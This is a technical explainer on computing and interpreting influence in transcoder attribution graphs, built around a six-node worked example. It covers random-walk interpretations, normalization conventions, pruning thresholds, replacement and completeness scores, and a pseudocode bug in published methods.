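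If a graph has no negative edges and no biases, influence is the total effect divided by the value of the logit. The six-node graph has negative edges, so the two measures differ. F1's total effect on Y is +2, less than F3's +3, but F1 has nearly twice F3's influence. F1's three paths contribute +4, −1 and −1 to its total effect, but all three add to its influence.

The glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as a "(signed)" contribution to the logit, but the procedure it cites, from Ameisen and colleagues, discards the signs before computing influence. An influence of 0.56 may therefore belong to a feature that raises the logit or to one that lowers it.

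### A walk backward from the logit

A node's influence on Y is also the probability that a random walk backward along the edges from Y passes through that node. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, with probability equal to that input's normalized weight. It ends when it reaches a node without inputs. From Y, the walk goes to F2 with probability 0.6, to F3 with probability 0.3 and to F1 with probability 0.1. From F2, it continues to F1 with probability 2/3 or to R with probability 1/3.

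To see why, consider the walk's position after a fixed number of steps. The chance that it goes from Y to k and then from k to s is the product of the two normalized weights. Summing over k gives the chance of being at s after two steps, which is also the entry of the squared matrix for Y and s. The same argument works for m steps and the m-th power. Adding up the powers therefore gives

$$B_{Ys} = \sum_{m \ge 1} \Pr(\text{the walk is at } s \text{ after } m \text{ steps})$$

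In general, a sum like this is the expected number of visits to s, which can be greater than 1 if the walk can return to s. An attribution graph has no loops, so the walk visits s at most once, and the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit.

This also explains why T and R add up to 1. Every feature has inputs with probabilities that sum to 1, so the walk can't stop at a feature. It can't go on forever either, so it must end at an embedding or error node, and it ends at exactly one. Here are all the possible walks:

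| Walk | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Y, F1, T | 0.1 × 1 | 0.10 |
| Y, F2, F1, T | 0.6 × 2/3 × 1 | 0.40 |
| Y, F2, R | 0.6 × 1/3 | 0.20 |
| Y, F3, T | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Y, F3, F1, T | 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 | 0.06 |

Four of the walks end at T, with a combined probability of 0.80, and one ends at R.

The influences of the features add up to 1.46 because some walks pass through two of them. Adding influences is therefore the wrong way to measure a group's importance. F1 and F2 have influences of 0.56 and 0.60, which sum to 1.16, but the chance that the walk passes through at least one of them is 0.76. Only the walk from Y through F3 directly to T avoids both.

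Hanna and Ameisen used a group measure of this kind to study whether language models plan ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", but only because the word after that is "accountant". They looked for features that represent the planned word and measured what proportion of the total flow from the inputs to the logits went through them. This proportion is the chance that the walk passes through at least one planning feature. It tended to be higher when the models correctly chose "an" than when they failed, but it was never large, probably because much of the flow runs through features that promote both "a" and "an".

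The walk leaves out biases, so their contributions count toward other nodes, as they do with signed shares. If one of F2's three units came from a bias and not from R, every walk that reached F2 would continue to F1. F1's influence would rise from 0.56 to 0.76 and T's from 0.80 to 1. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which treats attribution in layered networks as a backward random process, lets walks leave the network for a "cemetery", a state from which they never return. If an attribution graph had such a state, a third of the walks at F2 could end there, and F1 would keep its influence of 0.56.

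### More than one candidate token

Most graphs have several logit nodes. Ameisen and colleagues average these nodes' rows of B, weighting each row in proportion to its token's probability. In effect, the walk starts at a logit chosen at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often.

Suppose the six-node graph also has a candidate token Z, with a logit of 6.9 that comes entirely from F3. The logits of Y and Z differ by 1.1, which makes Y about three times as likely. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the weights in the average are 3/4 and 1/4:

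| Node | Influence on Y | Influence on Z | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| R | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| F2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| F3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.475 |

F3 had the lowest influence of the three features on Y alone, but it now ranks first by a small margin. Its direct effect is 3 on Y and 6.9 on Z, so it makes Y less likely relative to Z. The weighted average shows how strongly a node is connected to the candidate logits as a group, but not which token the node favors.

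To find out why the model prefers Y to Z, one can use the difference between their logits as the target. The circuit-tracer library supports this, as Hanna and colleagues describe. The direct effect of F3 on Y − Z is 3 − 6.9 = −3.9. Any equal contribution to both logits cancels before the absolute values are taken. For single logits, Hanna and Ameisen subtract the average unembedding vector, which removes only a node's average contribution to the logits across the vocabulary.

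The pseudocode in Ameisen and colleagues weights each row by the token's probability but never divides by the total, so it computes a weighted sum instead of the average they describe. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, every influence in the last column would be multiplied by 0.8, and T and R would add up to 0.8. The ranking stays the same, but raw scores from two prompts are comparable only after dividing each by the total probability of the logits in its graph, which can be low when a model has many plausible continuations.

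### Computing influence without an inverse

The inverse gives the influence of every node on every other node. That is more than a ranking requires, since a ranking uses only the influence on the logits. For that, one can follow the probabilities of the walk step by step. Let p be a row vector with the token probabilities at the logit nodes and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$v_1 = p\,\hat{A}, \qquad v_{m+1} = v_m\,\hat{A}, \qquad \text{influence} = v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + \dots$$

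Each product moves the walk one step back. Starting with probability 1 at Y, the six-node graph gives:

| Node | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| R | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.56 |
| F2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| F3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The fourth product is zero everywhere, and the calculation is finished. The result is exact.

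In a real graph with 10,000 nodes, multiplying a vector by the matrix takes 100 million multiplications. A path in a 30-layer model has at most 31 edges, so 31 of these products are enough. Together they take about 3 billion multiplications, while a general-purpose inverse takes on the order of a trillion. Working backward node by node, as for total effects, takes even less computation.

The backward passes that produce the edges take more computation than any of these calculations. Ameisen and colleagues report that the passes account for most of the computation for a graph, which grows in proportion to the number of active features. Programs can run many passes together. The package page from Hanna and colleagues says that circuit-tracer processes 256 targets per batch by default, so reaching its limit of 7,500 features takes about 30 batches. Hanna and Ameisen report times from a few seconds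 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

Long prompts make this harder because the number of active features grows linearly with prompt length, as Hanna and colleagues note, so the number of entries in the adjacency matrix grows with the square of the length. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token. At that rate, a 32-token prompt would have more than 7,500 active features.

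### Building the graph from its most influential nodes

Most of those features have very little influence, so tools can skip computing their inputs. But estimating a feature's influence requires at least part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build the graph and estimate influence at the same time. They first compute the edges into the logits and rank the features by their influence through the edges computed so far. They then run backward passes from the top k features, update the ranking with the new edges, and repeat until they have explored a target number of nodes.

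With k = 1, the six-node graph develops as follows:

| Nodes explored | T | R | F1 | F2 | F3 | Next to explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | F2 |
| Y, F2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | F1 |
| Y, F2, F1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | F3 |
| Y, F2, F1, F3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.30 | none |

F1 initially ranks last among the features because its direct edge to Y is weak. Exploring F2 reveals the strong path from F1 through F2, and F1 moves ahead of F3. A tool that chose features by their direct effects on the logit would have explored F3 before F1.

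If the tool stops before exploring F3, F3 counts as an error node. The walk ends there with probability 0.30, which still adds up to 1 with T's 0.50 and R's 0.20. The estimates can only be too low, because a backward pass finds all the edges into a node at once and later passes don't change them. Any influence missing from an estimate must come from walks that stopped at unexplored features, so no estimate here can be more than 0.30 too low. F1's estimate is 0.06 too low. In practice, the tool can stop when little probability remains on unexplored features, because further passes can't change the ranking much.

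How often to update the ranking is a trade-off between better choices and extra computation. Hanna and Ameisen update it only intermittently.

Mazur and colleagues use the same approach for image generators, where a complete graph is even less practical. With an image represented by 1,024 tokens, a typical target in layer 15 would need on the order of 10,000 backward passes before the method began to trace the inputs of the features it found. They call a feature "discovered" if it is the source of at least one edge, and "expanded" once they have computed its own inputs. In each round of scoring, they invert a matrix that covers only the expanded features, then score each remaining candidate with a short sum over its edges into the expanded features. They put discovered features that they never expand into "truncation-error" nodes, so the contributions into each target still add up.

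### Multiplying from the correct side

Anyone who implements the algorithm from the published pseudocode will run into an error in it. Ameisen and colleagues index their matrix with targets in the rows and sources in the columns, and their text correctly says to average the rows of B that belong to the logits. In matrix notation, the weights have to be on the left:

$$\text{influence} = p\,B, \qquad \text{influence}_s = \sum_t p_t\, B_{ts}$$

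But the pseudocode calls `matrix_multiply(B, logit_weights)`, which puts them on the right. Read literally, this computes

$$\sum_s B_{ts}\, p_s$$

which is the influence of the logits on each node t. Logits have no outgoing edges, so their columns in B contain only zeros, and the result is zero for every node. Because B is square, the multiplication works from either side, and a program gives no warning about mismatched dimensions.

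The function that selects nodes divides by the sum of all influences, which is now zero. In common numerical libraries, 0/0 gives "not a number", and comparing that with a threshold is always false, so the function keeps no nodes, an obvious failure. The function that selects edges has the same error but then replaces the logits' own scores with their probabilities, so edges into the logits get sensible scores while all other edges get zero. If someone corrects only the first function, the program will produce a graph with features connected directly to the output but not to each other. A reader could easily mistake this for a finding about the model.

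The fix is to write `matrix_multiply(logit_weights, B)` or to transpose B. If the sources are in the rows, as in the matrix Mazur and colleagues use, the weights do belong on the right, and each column has to be normalized. Normalizing each row of that matrix is a different error, which makes each node's outputs, rather than its inputs, add up to 1. The walk then runs forward, and in a graph with one logit it always ends at that logit, so every node gets an influence of exactly 1.

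In a complete graph, the influences of the embedding and error nodes must add up to the total probability in p, which is 1 for the six-node graph. Checking this sum catches both mistakes, because multiplying from the wrong side gives 0 and normalizing the outputs gives 2.

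## Absolute values, clamping and other normalizations compared

Before summing over paths, the standard influence calculation takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total for all edges into the same target. Published methods differ on both steps, so they can give quite different numbers for the same graph.

There are four main conventions. Each replaces the direct effect of source s on target t with its own matrix entry:

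$$\text{Absolute:}\ \ \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_k |A_{k\to t}|} \qquad\qquad \text{Clamped:}\ \ \frac{\max(A_{s\to t},\,0)}{\sum_k \max(A_{k\to t},\,0)}$$

$$\text{Signed share:}\ \ \frac{A_{s\to t}}{a_t} \qquad\qquad \text{Unnormalized:}\ \ A_{s\to t}$$

Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values in their pseudocode and mention clamping, which sets negative effects to zero, as an alternative. The signed share is the matrix N from the exact calculation. Liu and colleagues sum the direct effects as they are. For the six-node graph, the sums over all paths to Y are:

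| Convention | T | R | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Clamped | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Signed share | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Unnormalized | 44 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| True total effect | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Only the signed shares recover the true effects, which are 8 times the shares. The unnormalized sums are the raw edge products from earlier, which count intermediate activations twice. Among the three features, F1 ranks second with absolute values or clamping, last with signed shares and first without normalization.

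### How cancellation changes the shares

The three normalized conventions differ only because some targets have negative inputs. Take a target with a positive pre-activation h, and let n be the combined size of the negative effects into it. If the graph is complete and has no biases, the positive effects must add up to h + n. The denominators are then

$$\text{signed: } h, \qquad \text{clamped: } h + n, \qquad \text{absolute: } h + 2n$$

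These are 8, 9 and 10 for Y, and 3, 4 and 5 for F3. F1 and F2 have no negative inputs, so the edges into them have the same normalized weights under all three conventions.

Signed division therefore gives a positive edge its largest share, and absolute values give it its smallest. R is a clear example because its only path to Y runs through F2 and has no negative edges. R supplies 2 of the 8 units of Y, a share of 0.25. Clamping lowers this share to 0.22, and absolute values lower it to 0.20. Since R is an error node, its influence understates how much of this logit the transcoders failed to explain. The shares of T and R always add up to 1, so T's share rises by as much as R's falls.

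F1 has inhibitory paths as well, and the conventions disagree most about those:

| Path | Absolute | Clamped | Signed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 → Y | 0.10 | 0 | −0.125 |
| F1 → F2 → Y | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| F1 → F3 → Y | 0.06 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Sum | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Taking absolute values counts F1's inhibition of Y as another 0.16 of importance. This is reasonable for deciding which nodes to show a reader, since inhibitory paths are part of the explanation, but the result doesn't measure how much F1 raised Y.

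Clamping has a worse problem with strong inhibitors. The extra source with a direct effect of −7.9 reduces Y from 8 to 0.1, but clamping gives it zero influence and leaves the shares of T and R at 0.78 and 0.22. Clamping also cuts off any node that acts only through inhibitory edges, including one that inhibits an inhibitor and so raises the output. If a feature has only negative inputs and is active because of a positive bias, clamping removes all its inputs.

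Absolute shares can understate an input's effect when large inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a feature receives +50, −49 and +1, which gives it an activation of 2. The third input has an absolute share of only 0.01, but removing it would halve the activation. Its signed share of 0.5 reflects this effect, but the other two inputs have signed shares of 25 and −24.5, which are hard to interpret as percentages.

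The sum of absolute values also depends on how finely the graph divides its nodes. If a feature is active at two token positions, with effects of +5 and −4 on the same target, it adds 9 to the denominator as two separate nodes but only 1 as a merged node. Mazur and colleagues merge positions to make their graphs of image generators readable, but only after they finish exploring the graph, because a feature whose effects cancel across positions might otherwise never enter it.

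### Attribution flow

The attribution flow of Arora and colleagues carries the signed convention over to edges. Dividing by the target's activation looks risky, since a neuron's activation can be close to zero. But the formula also multiplies by the target's total effect, which is itself the activation times the per-unit total effect P, so the activation cancels:

$$\text{flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{A_{s\to t}}{a_t}\; a_t\, P_{Yt} = A_{s\to t}\, P_{Yt}$$

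An edge's flow is therefore its direct effect times the effect that one unit of its target has on the output. Code that uses the second form never divides by a small number.

The unsigned counterpart is an edge's normalized absolute weight times the influence of its target, and the two can rank edges in opposite orders. T has two outgoing edges, both with a direct effect of +4:

| Edge | Unsigned score | Flow |
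|---|---|---|
| T → F1 | 1 × 0.56 = 0.56 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| T → F3 | 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 | 4 × 1 = 4 |

The edge into F1 has the higher unsigned score because all three of F1's paths to Y add to it. But two of those paths oppose the third, so each unit of F1 raises Y by only half a unit, while each unit of F3 raises it by a full unit.

When Arora and colleagues compared direct with total effects on subject–verb agreement, they used flows for both. They also tried flows from integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten scaled-down values of the source's activation. They measured the faithfulness of a circuit C as

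$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average activation. A circuit that fully preserves the model's preference scores 1.

Direct effects also outperform integrated gradients. According to the paper, the roughly 100,000 edges in the successful circuit are 10% of the candidates. But the paper also gives a maximum of 500,000 candidates per example, which would make the share at least 20%.

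All three methods used the same flow formula and kept the edges with the largest absolute values, so the experiment doesn't compare flow with unsigned influence, or selection by absolute value with selection by sign.

In the same paper, Arora and colleagues use a signed rule for nodes. In a case study on state capitals, they kept a neuron if its attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. This left 257 neurons on a prompt about the state containing Dallas. Taken literally, the rule discards every neuron that lowers those logits overall, however strongly.

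### Choosing edges by magnitude or by sign

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether a circuit improves when a fixed proportion of its edges must have positive scores. An edge's score estimates how much the edge contributes to performance on a task, averaged over many examples. The nodes are model components, such as attention heads, rather than transcoder features.

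A positive score therefore means that the edge helps with the task. The closest equivalent in an attribution graph is a positive flow, not a positive direct effect. If a feature lowers the correct logit, an edge that excites it has a positive direct effect but a negative flow.

The study used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which plots faithfulness against circuit size and computes two measures from the curve. The area under the curve rewards circuits for doing the task well. The area between the curve and 1 penalizes any departure from the full model's behavior, including doing the task better than the full model does. The benchmark's standard procedure ranks edges by signed score for the first measure and by absolute score for the second.

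For the second measure, Nikankin and colleagues argue that ranking by magnitude selects too many negative edges. Given a budget of k edges and a ratio r, they instead take the rk highest-scoring positive edges first, then fill the remaining places by magnitude. With a budget of 100 and a ratio of 0.6, at least 60 edges are positive. They tried ratios from 0.3 to 0.9 and chose the best one for each model and task.

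They also replaced the usual greedy algorithm, which builds a circuit backward from the output, with an integer linear program (ILP) that searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The table shows how far each circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so lower is better. The tasks are identifying an indirect object (IOI), answering multiple-choice questions (MCQA) and answering easy science questions (ARC-E).

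| Model and task | Greedy, validation | Greedy + quota, validation | ILP, validation | ILP + quota, validation | Greedy, test | ILP + quota, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0411 | 0.0221 | 0.0370 | 0.0370 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0254 | 0.0217 | 0.0242 | 0.0242 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0564 | 0.0606 | 0.0646 | 0.0590 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.1403 | 0.1484 | 0.1348 | 0.1348 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 |
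| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.1234 | 0.1058 | 0.1253 | 0.1047 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 |
| Gemma-2, ARC-E | 0.0417 | 0.0548 | 0.0477 | 0.0477 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 |

With the greedy algorithm, the quota helped in three of the six cases and hurt in the other three. Its best result was on GPT-2, where it nearly halved the distance. These results probably make the quota look better than it is, because Nikankin and colleagues chose the ratios on the same validation data.

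On the test data, the ILP with a quota of positive edges beat the greedy baseline in four cases, by 1% to 5%. These were the four cases where adding the quota to the ILP had made no difference on the validation data. In the two cases where it had made a difference, both with Gemma-2, the ILP with the quota did worse than the baseline on the test data. So the gains on the test data probably come from the ILP, and the evidence for the quota is weak. Nikankin and colleagues note that the best ratio varies between models and tasks and needs tuning for each.

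Their findings on unstable signs are more useful for attribution graphs. When they computed the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on the IOI task were positive in some samples and negative in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the share was 6.5%. Keeping only edges with a consistent sign improved the task-performance measure in all six validation cases, but it could make the distance measure much worse. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the distance rose from 0.0254 to 0.2849.

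Each edge of an attribution graph has one sign on a single prompt, but effects of opposite sign can cancel when graphs are averaged over many prompts. An edge with an effect of +5 on half of the prompts and −5 on the other half averages to zero.

### Path sums over sentences

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the path sum on a much coarser graph, whose nodes are the tokens or sentences of a prompt and of the model's answer. Each edge measures how much an earlier piece of text affected a later one. This can be computed with any existing attribution method, such as removing a sentence and measuring how much the probability of the later text falls.

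Walker and Ewetz clamp the negative scores, normalize each row and compute

$$B = \hat{A}\,(I - \hat{A})^{-1}$$

which is the same matrix as (I − Â)⁻¹ − I. Its rows trace each part of an answer back to the prompt through the model's intermediate reasoning. The paper also gives a row-by-row version of the sum. Applied literally, that version stops at paths of two edges, and it matches the matrix formula only if each step uses the row as the previous steps have already updated it.

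Walker and Ewetz found that the path sum, which includes indirect paths, beat direct effects alone in all 120 comparisons across four models, three datasets, five attribution methods and two metrics. They tested each attribution by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracking how quickly the probability of the original output fell.

The case for clamping is less clear. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would make magnitudes unstable, flip signs along a path and cancel out information. They tested the alternatives on 100 inputs, using sentence removal as the attribution method. These are the areas under the probability curve, where lower is better:

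| Model | Clamped and normalized | Clamped only | Raw signed scores | Direct effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 | 0.241–0.246 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.179–0.182 |

Nearly all of the improvement over raw scores came from normalization, and clamping on its own made almost no difference. With a second method, based on attention and integrated gradients, all the differences were tiny, and clamping without normalization did best by a small margin on the 8B model. The exploding values in Walker and Ewetz's examples also appear with clamped scores, so negative signs can't be the main cause. Walker and Ewetz did not test signed scores with normalization.

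In a transcoder graph, positive and negative effects should be allowed to cancel. F1 affects Y by +4, −1 and −1 along different paths, so its total influence is 2. The case for keeping signs is weaker for sentence-level scores because they need not be terms of a linear sum. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would change the answer. A signed path sum over such scores has no exact total to recover, so clamping loses less than it does in a transcoder graph.

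### Path sums for editing facts and explaining images

Liu and colleagues, who use transcoder graphs to edit facts, keep the signs and normalize only after summing over paths. Normalizing this late rescales all the scores for one target but can't remove the extra activations from the products. They then rank the edges into each target by the total score of the source, from highest to lowest. In the six-node graph, this would put F1 → Y first, with a score of 8, ahead of F2 → Y with 6, even though the direct effects are −1 and +6. Strongly inhibitory sources rank last, so they are the first to drop out.

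Mazur and colleagues use unsigned influence to choose which features to explore and keep. They vary this when scoring a feature they have not yet explored, multiplying the raw size of its edge by the normalized influence of the edge's target. Features that feed strongly driven targets therefore score higher than they would under full normalization.

To check how complete a finished graph is, they return to signed effects and compare the sum of the target's edges with its pre-activation h minus its bias b:

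$$\delta = \frac{\left|\sum_s A_{s\to t} - (h_t - b_t)\right|}{|h_t - b_t|}$$

Deleting the edge F1 → Y from the six-node graph, for example, would leave a sum of 9 instead of 8, an error of 12.5%. Mazur and colleagues measured this error for 86 target features, some in the part of the model that processes the image and some in the part that processes the prompt. Before pruning, the mean error was 7.86% for image features and 5.14% for text features. Pruning raised these means to 12.38% and 9.13%, respectively.

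Individual image graphs had errors from 0.4% to 29% before pruning. Some of that spread arises because the same missing amount is a larger percentage of a smaller pre-activation. An error can also be low by chance. In some graphs, pruning reduced the error because the deleted edges happened to offset what was already missing.

Signed effects also show how much of the target's value each kind of node supplies. For text targets, features supplied 84% of the total on average, and error nodes supplied 3.5%. For image targets, features supplied 46% and error nodes 30%, so Mazur and colleagues treat an image graph as accounting for only about half of its target. Unsigned influence can't give this breakdown reliably, as R's drop from 0.25 to 0.20 shows.

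### Several meanings of "influence"

Papers use the word "influence" for different quantities. Ameisen et al. and Mazur et al. use it for sums of absolute values, Walker and Ewetz call their clamped sum "total influence", and Liu et al. use it for signed direct effects. A value below 0 or above 1 rules out the absolute and clamped conventions, but a value such as 0.56 fits all three, so only the formula reliably shows which one a paper uses.

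The difference matters when someone uses influence to decide which features to change. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the capital of a different US state by suppressing features linked to one state and amplifying features linked to another. They succeeded in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps when they grouped features by concept, but in 4.2% when they instead took the most influential features with the same total influence. An unsigned score doesn't show which concept a feature represents or whether the feature supports or opposes the answer. Either limitation could explain the lower success rate, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

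## Using influence to prune and score graphs

Ranking a graph's nodes by influence doesn't determine how many to show. Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first and then edges, and they use the same path sums to score how much of the computation a graph explains. Their default settings typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, though the exact numbers depend on prompt length. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

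### Pruning nodes

The node cutoff applies to cumulative influence. The algorithm sorts the nodes from most to least influential, adds up their influences in that order and stops at about 80% of the total. In the six-node graph, the influences sum to 2.46:

| Node | Influence | Running total | Share of 2.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32.5% |
| F2 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 56.9% |
| F1 | 0.56 | 1.96 | 79.7% |
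| F3 | 0.30 | 2.26 | 91.9% |
| R | 0.20 | 2.46 | 100% |
| Y | 0 | 2.46 | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps a node if the share in its row is at most 80%. Taken literally, this keeps T, F2 and F1 but drops F3, which adds 3 of the logit's 8 units. Hanna and Ameisen describe a different rule, which keeps the smallest number of top nodes whose combined influence reaches 80%. T, F2 and F1 fall just short of that, so this rule also keeps F3 and drops only R and Y. Ties aside, the two rules never differ by more than one node, so the difference hardly matters in a graph with thousands of nodes.

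The package page from Hanna and colleagues gives a third description of circuit-tracer's default threshold of 0.8, "keep nodes with cumulative influence >= threshold". Applying this rule to each row of the table separately would keep F3, R and Y and delete the three most influential nodes. The wording makes sense only if it refers to the combined influence of all the kept nodes, which must reach the threshold. With that reading, it agrees with Hanna and Ameisen.

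None of these rules keeps Y, because a logit has zero influence and always ranks last, so an implementation has to exempt logit nodes from pruning. It also makes sense to exempt the prompt's tokens, because a token's lack of influence can be informative. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues find that "National" has minimal influence on the answer. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph leaves out. A reader is more likely to notice the token's low influence if "National" is still in the graph.

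The 80% is also easy to misread, because a backward walk from the logit counts toward the sum of influences once for every node it visits. T, F2 and F1 account for 79.7% of that sum, but only half of the walks (by probability) stay within them. The rest pass through F3 or R. Ameisen and colleagues say that their thresholds correspond only "very roughly" to a percentage of influence, and that they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read.

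The probability of the lost walks is guaranteed not to exceed the sum of the dropped nodes' influences, which is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 for F3 and R. This bound is exact here because no walk visits both nodes. In a large graph it would be very loose, since many of the dropped nodes lie on the same walks.

### Pruning edges

Removing a node also removes its edges. If a tenth of the nodes remain, about a hundredth of the node pairs remain, so pruning nodes probably accounts for most of the 500-fold reduction in edges. Pruning edges would then contribute a further factor of about five.

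An edge's score is its normalized weight times the influence of its target:

$$\text{score}_{s \to t} = \hat{A}_{ts} \times \text{influence}_t$$

For a logit, the token's probability takes the place of the influence. The score is the probability that the backward walk uses the edge. In the full six-node graph, with Y's probability set to 1, the scores are:

| Edge | Calculation | Score | Direct effect |
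|---|---|---|---|
| F2 → Y | 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 | +6 |
| T → F1 | 1 × 0.56 | 0.56 | +4 |
| F1 → F2 | 2/3 × 0.60 | 0.40 | +2 |
| F3 → Y | 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 | +3 |
| T → F3 | 0.8 × 0.30 | 0.24 | +4 |
| R → F2 | 1/3 × 0.60 | 0.20 | +1 |
| F1 → Y | 0.1 × 1 | 0.10 | −1 |
| F1 → F3 | 0.2 × 0.30 | 0.06 | −1 |

The two inhibitory edges rank last, and pruning removes F1 → F3 first. The score ignores signs, so their low rank reflects their small magnitudes.

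The default cutoff for edges is 98%. Unlike the node function, the edge function in the pseudocode keeps the item that crosses the threshold. The top seven edges reach 97.6%, so the function also keeps the eighth and removes none. The code example in the circuit-tracer paper by Hanna and colleagues uses 95%, which would drop F1 → F3. F3 would then appear to receive 4 units, although its activation is 3. Dropping both inhibitory edges would double F1's apparent total effect on Y, from 2 to 4.

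The edge function runs after node pruning and renormalizes the remaining edges. Suppose the literal node cut has removed F3 and R, with Y exempt. Y's remaining inputs, −1 and 6, get weights of 1/7 and 6/7, and F1 becomes the only input to F2. All four remaining edges survive the 98% cut. The graph now includes an inhibitory edge of −1 but lacks F3's contribution of +3, so the visible edges into Y add up to 5 instead of 8. Every walk ends at T, so the token appears to explain the whole logit.

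### Replacement score and completeness score

Before pruning, influence can show how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The replacement score is the share of walks that end at a token and not at an error node. With I for a node's influence on the logits,

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I + \sum_{\text{errors}} I}$$

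For the six-node graph this is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80.

The completeness score looks at individual steps instead of whole walks. It is the share of all edge scores that belongs to edges from tokens and features. Since the scores of a node's outgoing edges add up to its influence, the formula is short:

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{errors}} I}{\sum_{\text{all nodes}} I}$$

The example gives 1 − 0.20/2.46 = 0.92. Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. The walk from Y through F2 to R counts entirely against the replacement score, but one of its two steps, from Y to F2, still counts toward completeness.

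### Average path length

A graph whose tokens reach the logit in a few steps is easier to interpret than one with long chains. Ameisen and colleagues add up the powers of the normalized matrix only as far as a chosen length, which shows how much of the tokens' influence travels along paths no longer than that. In the six-node graph, paths of two edges carry 0.34 of T's influence and paths of three edges carry 0.46. The average length is

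$$\frac{2 \times 0.34 + 3 \times 0.46}{0.80} = 2.58$$

The influence matrix B gives the same result without separating the lengths:

$$\text{average length} = 1 + \frac{(B^2)_{YT}}{B_{YT}} = 1 + \frac{1.26}{0.80} = 2.58$$

This works because B² counts each path once for each intermediate node, and a path has one more edge than it has intermediate nodes. For several tokens, one sums the numerator and the denominator separately over all of them before dividing.

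### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

These measures make it possible to compare transcoder designs. Ameisen and colleagues give the following values for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each design:

| Measure | Prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | An analogy about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | A patent-office phrase ending in "telephone" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
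| Completeness score | The same phrase | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Each value comes from a single example graph, but the cross-layer design also scores better on average over a larger set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found that changing the design improved the scores more than any other choice they tested. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

The two designs have nearly equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores, and the per-layer graph's longer paths probably explain most of the difference. A walk counts toward the replacement score only if it avoids error nodes at every step. If each step avoided them with a probability equal to the completeness score, the chance that a whole walk would avoid them would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer graph and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer one. These estimates are close to the measured replacement scores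 of 0.61 and 0.37, even though the path lengths used as exponents come from a different prompt.

Many of the extra steps are repetitions. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The cross-layer graph replaces these features with ones in layer 1. The repetition may be necessary because the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so a signal has to grow too or it will become small relative to later contributions. One cross-layer feature can make the signal grow by adding to many layers. A per-layer graph needs a feature in each layer, and if the transcoders miss one, the trace breaks.

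Shorter paths aren't necessarily more faithful, however. In the same per-layer graph, Copenhagen features excite a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate despite its shorter paths.

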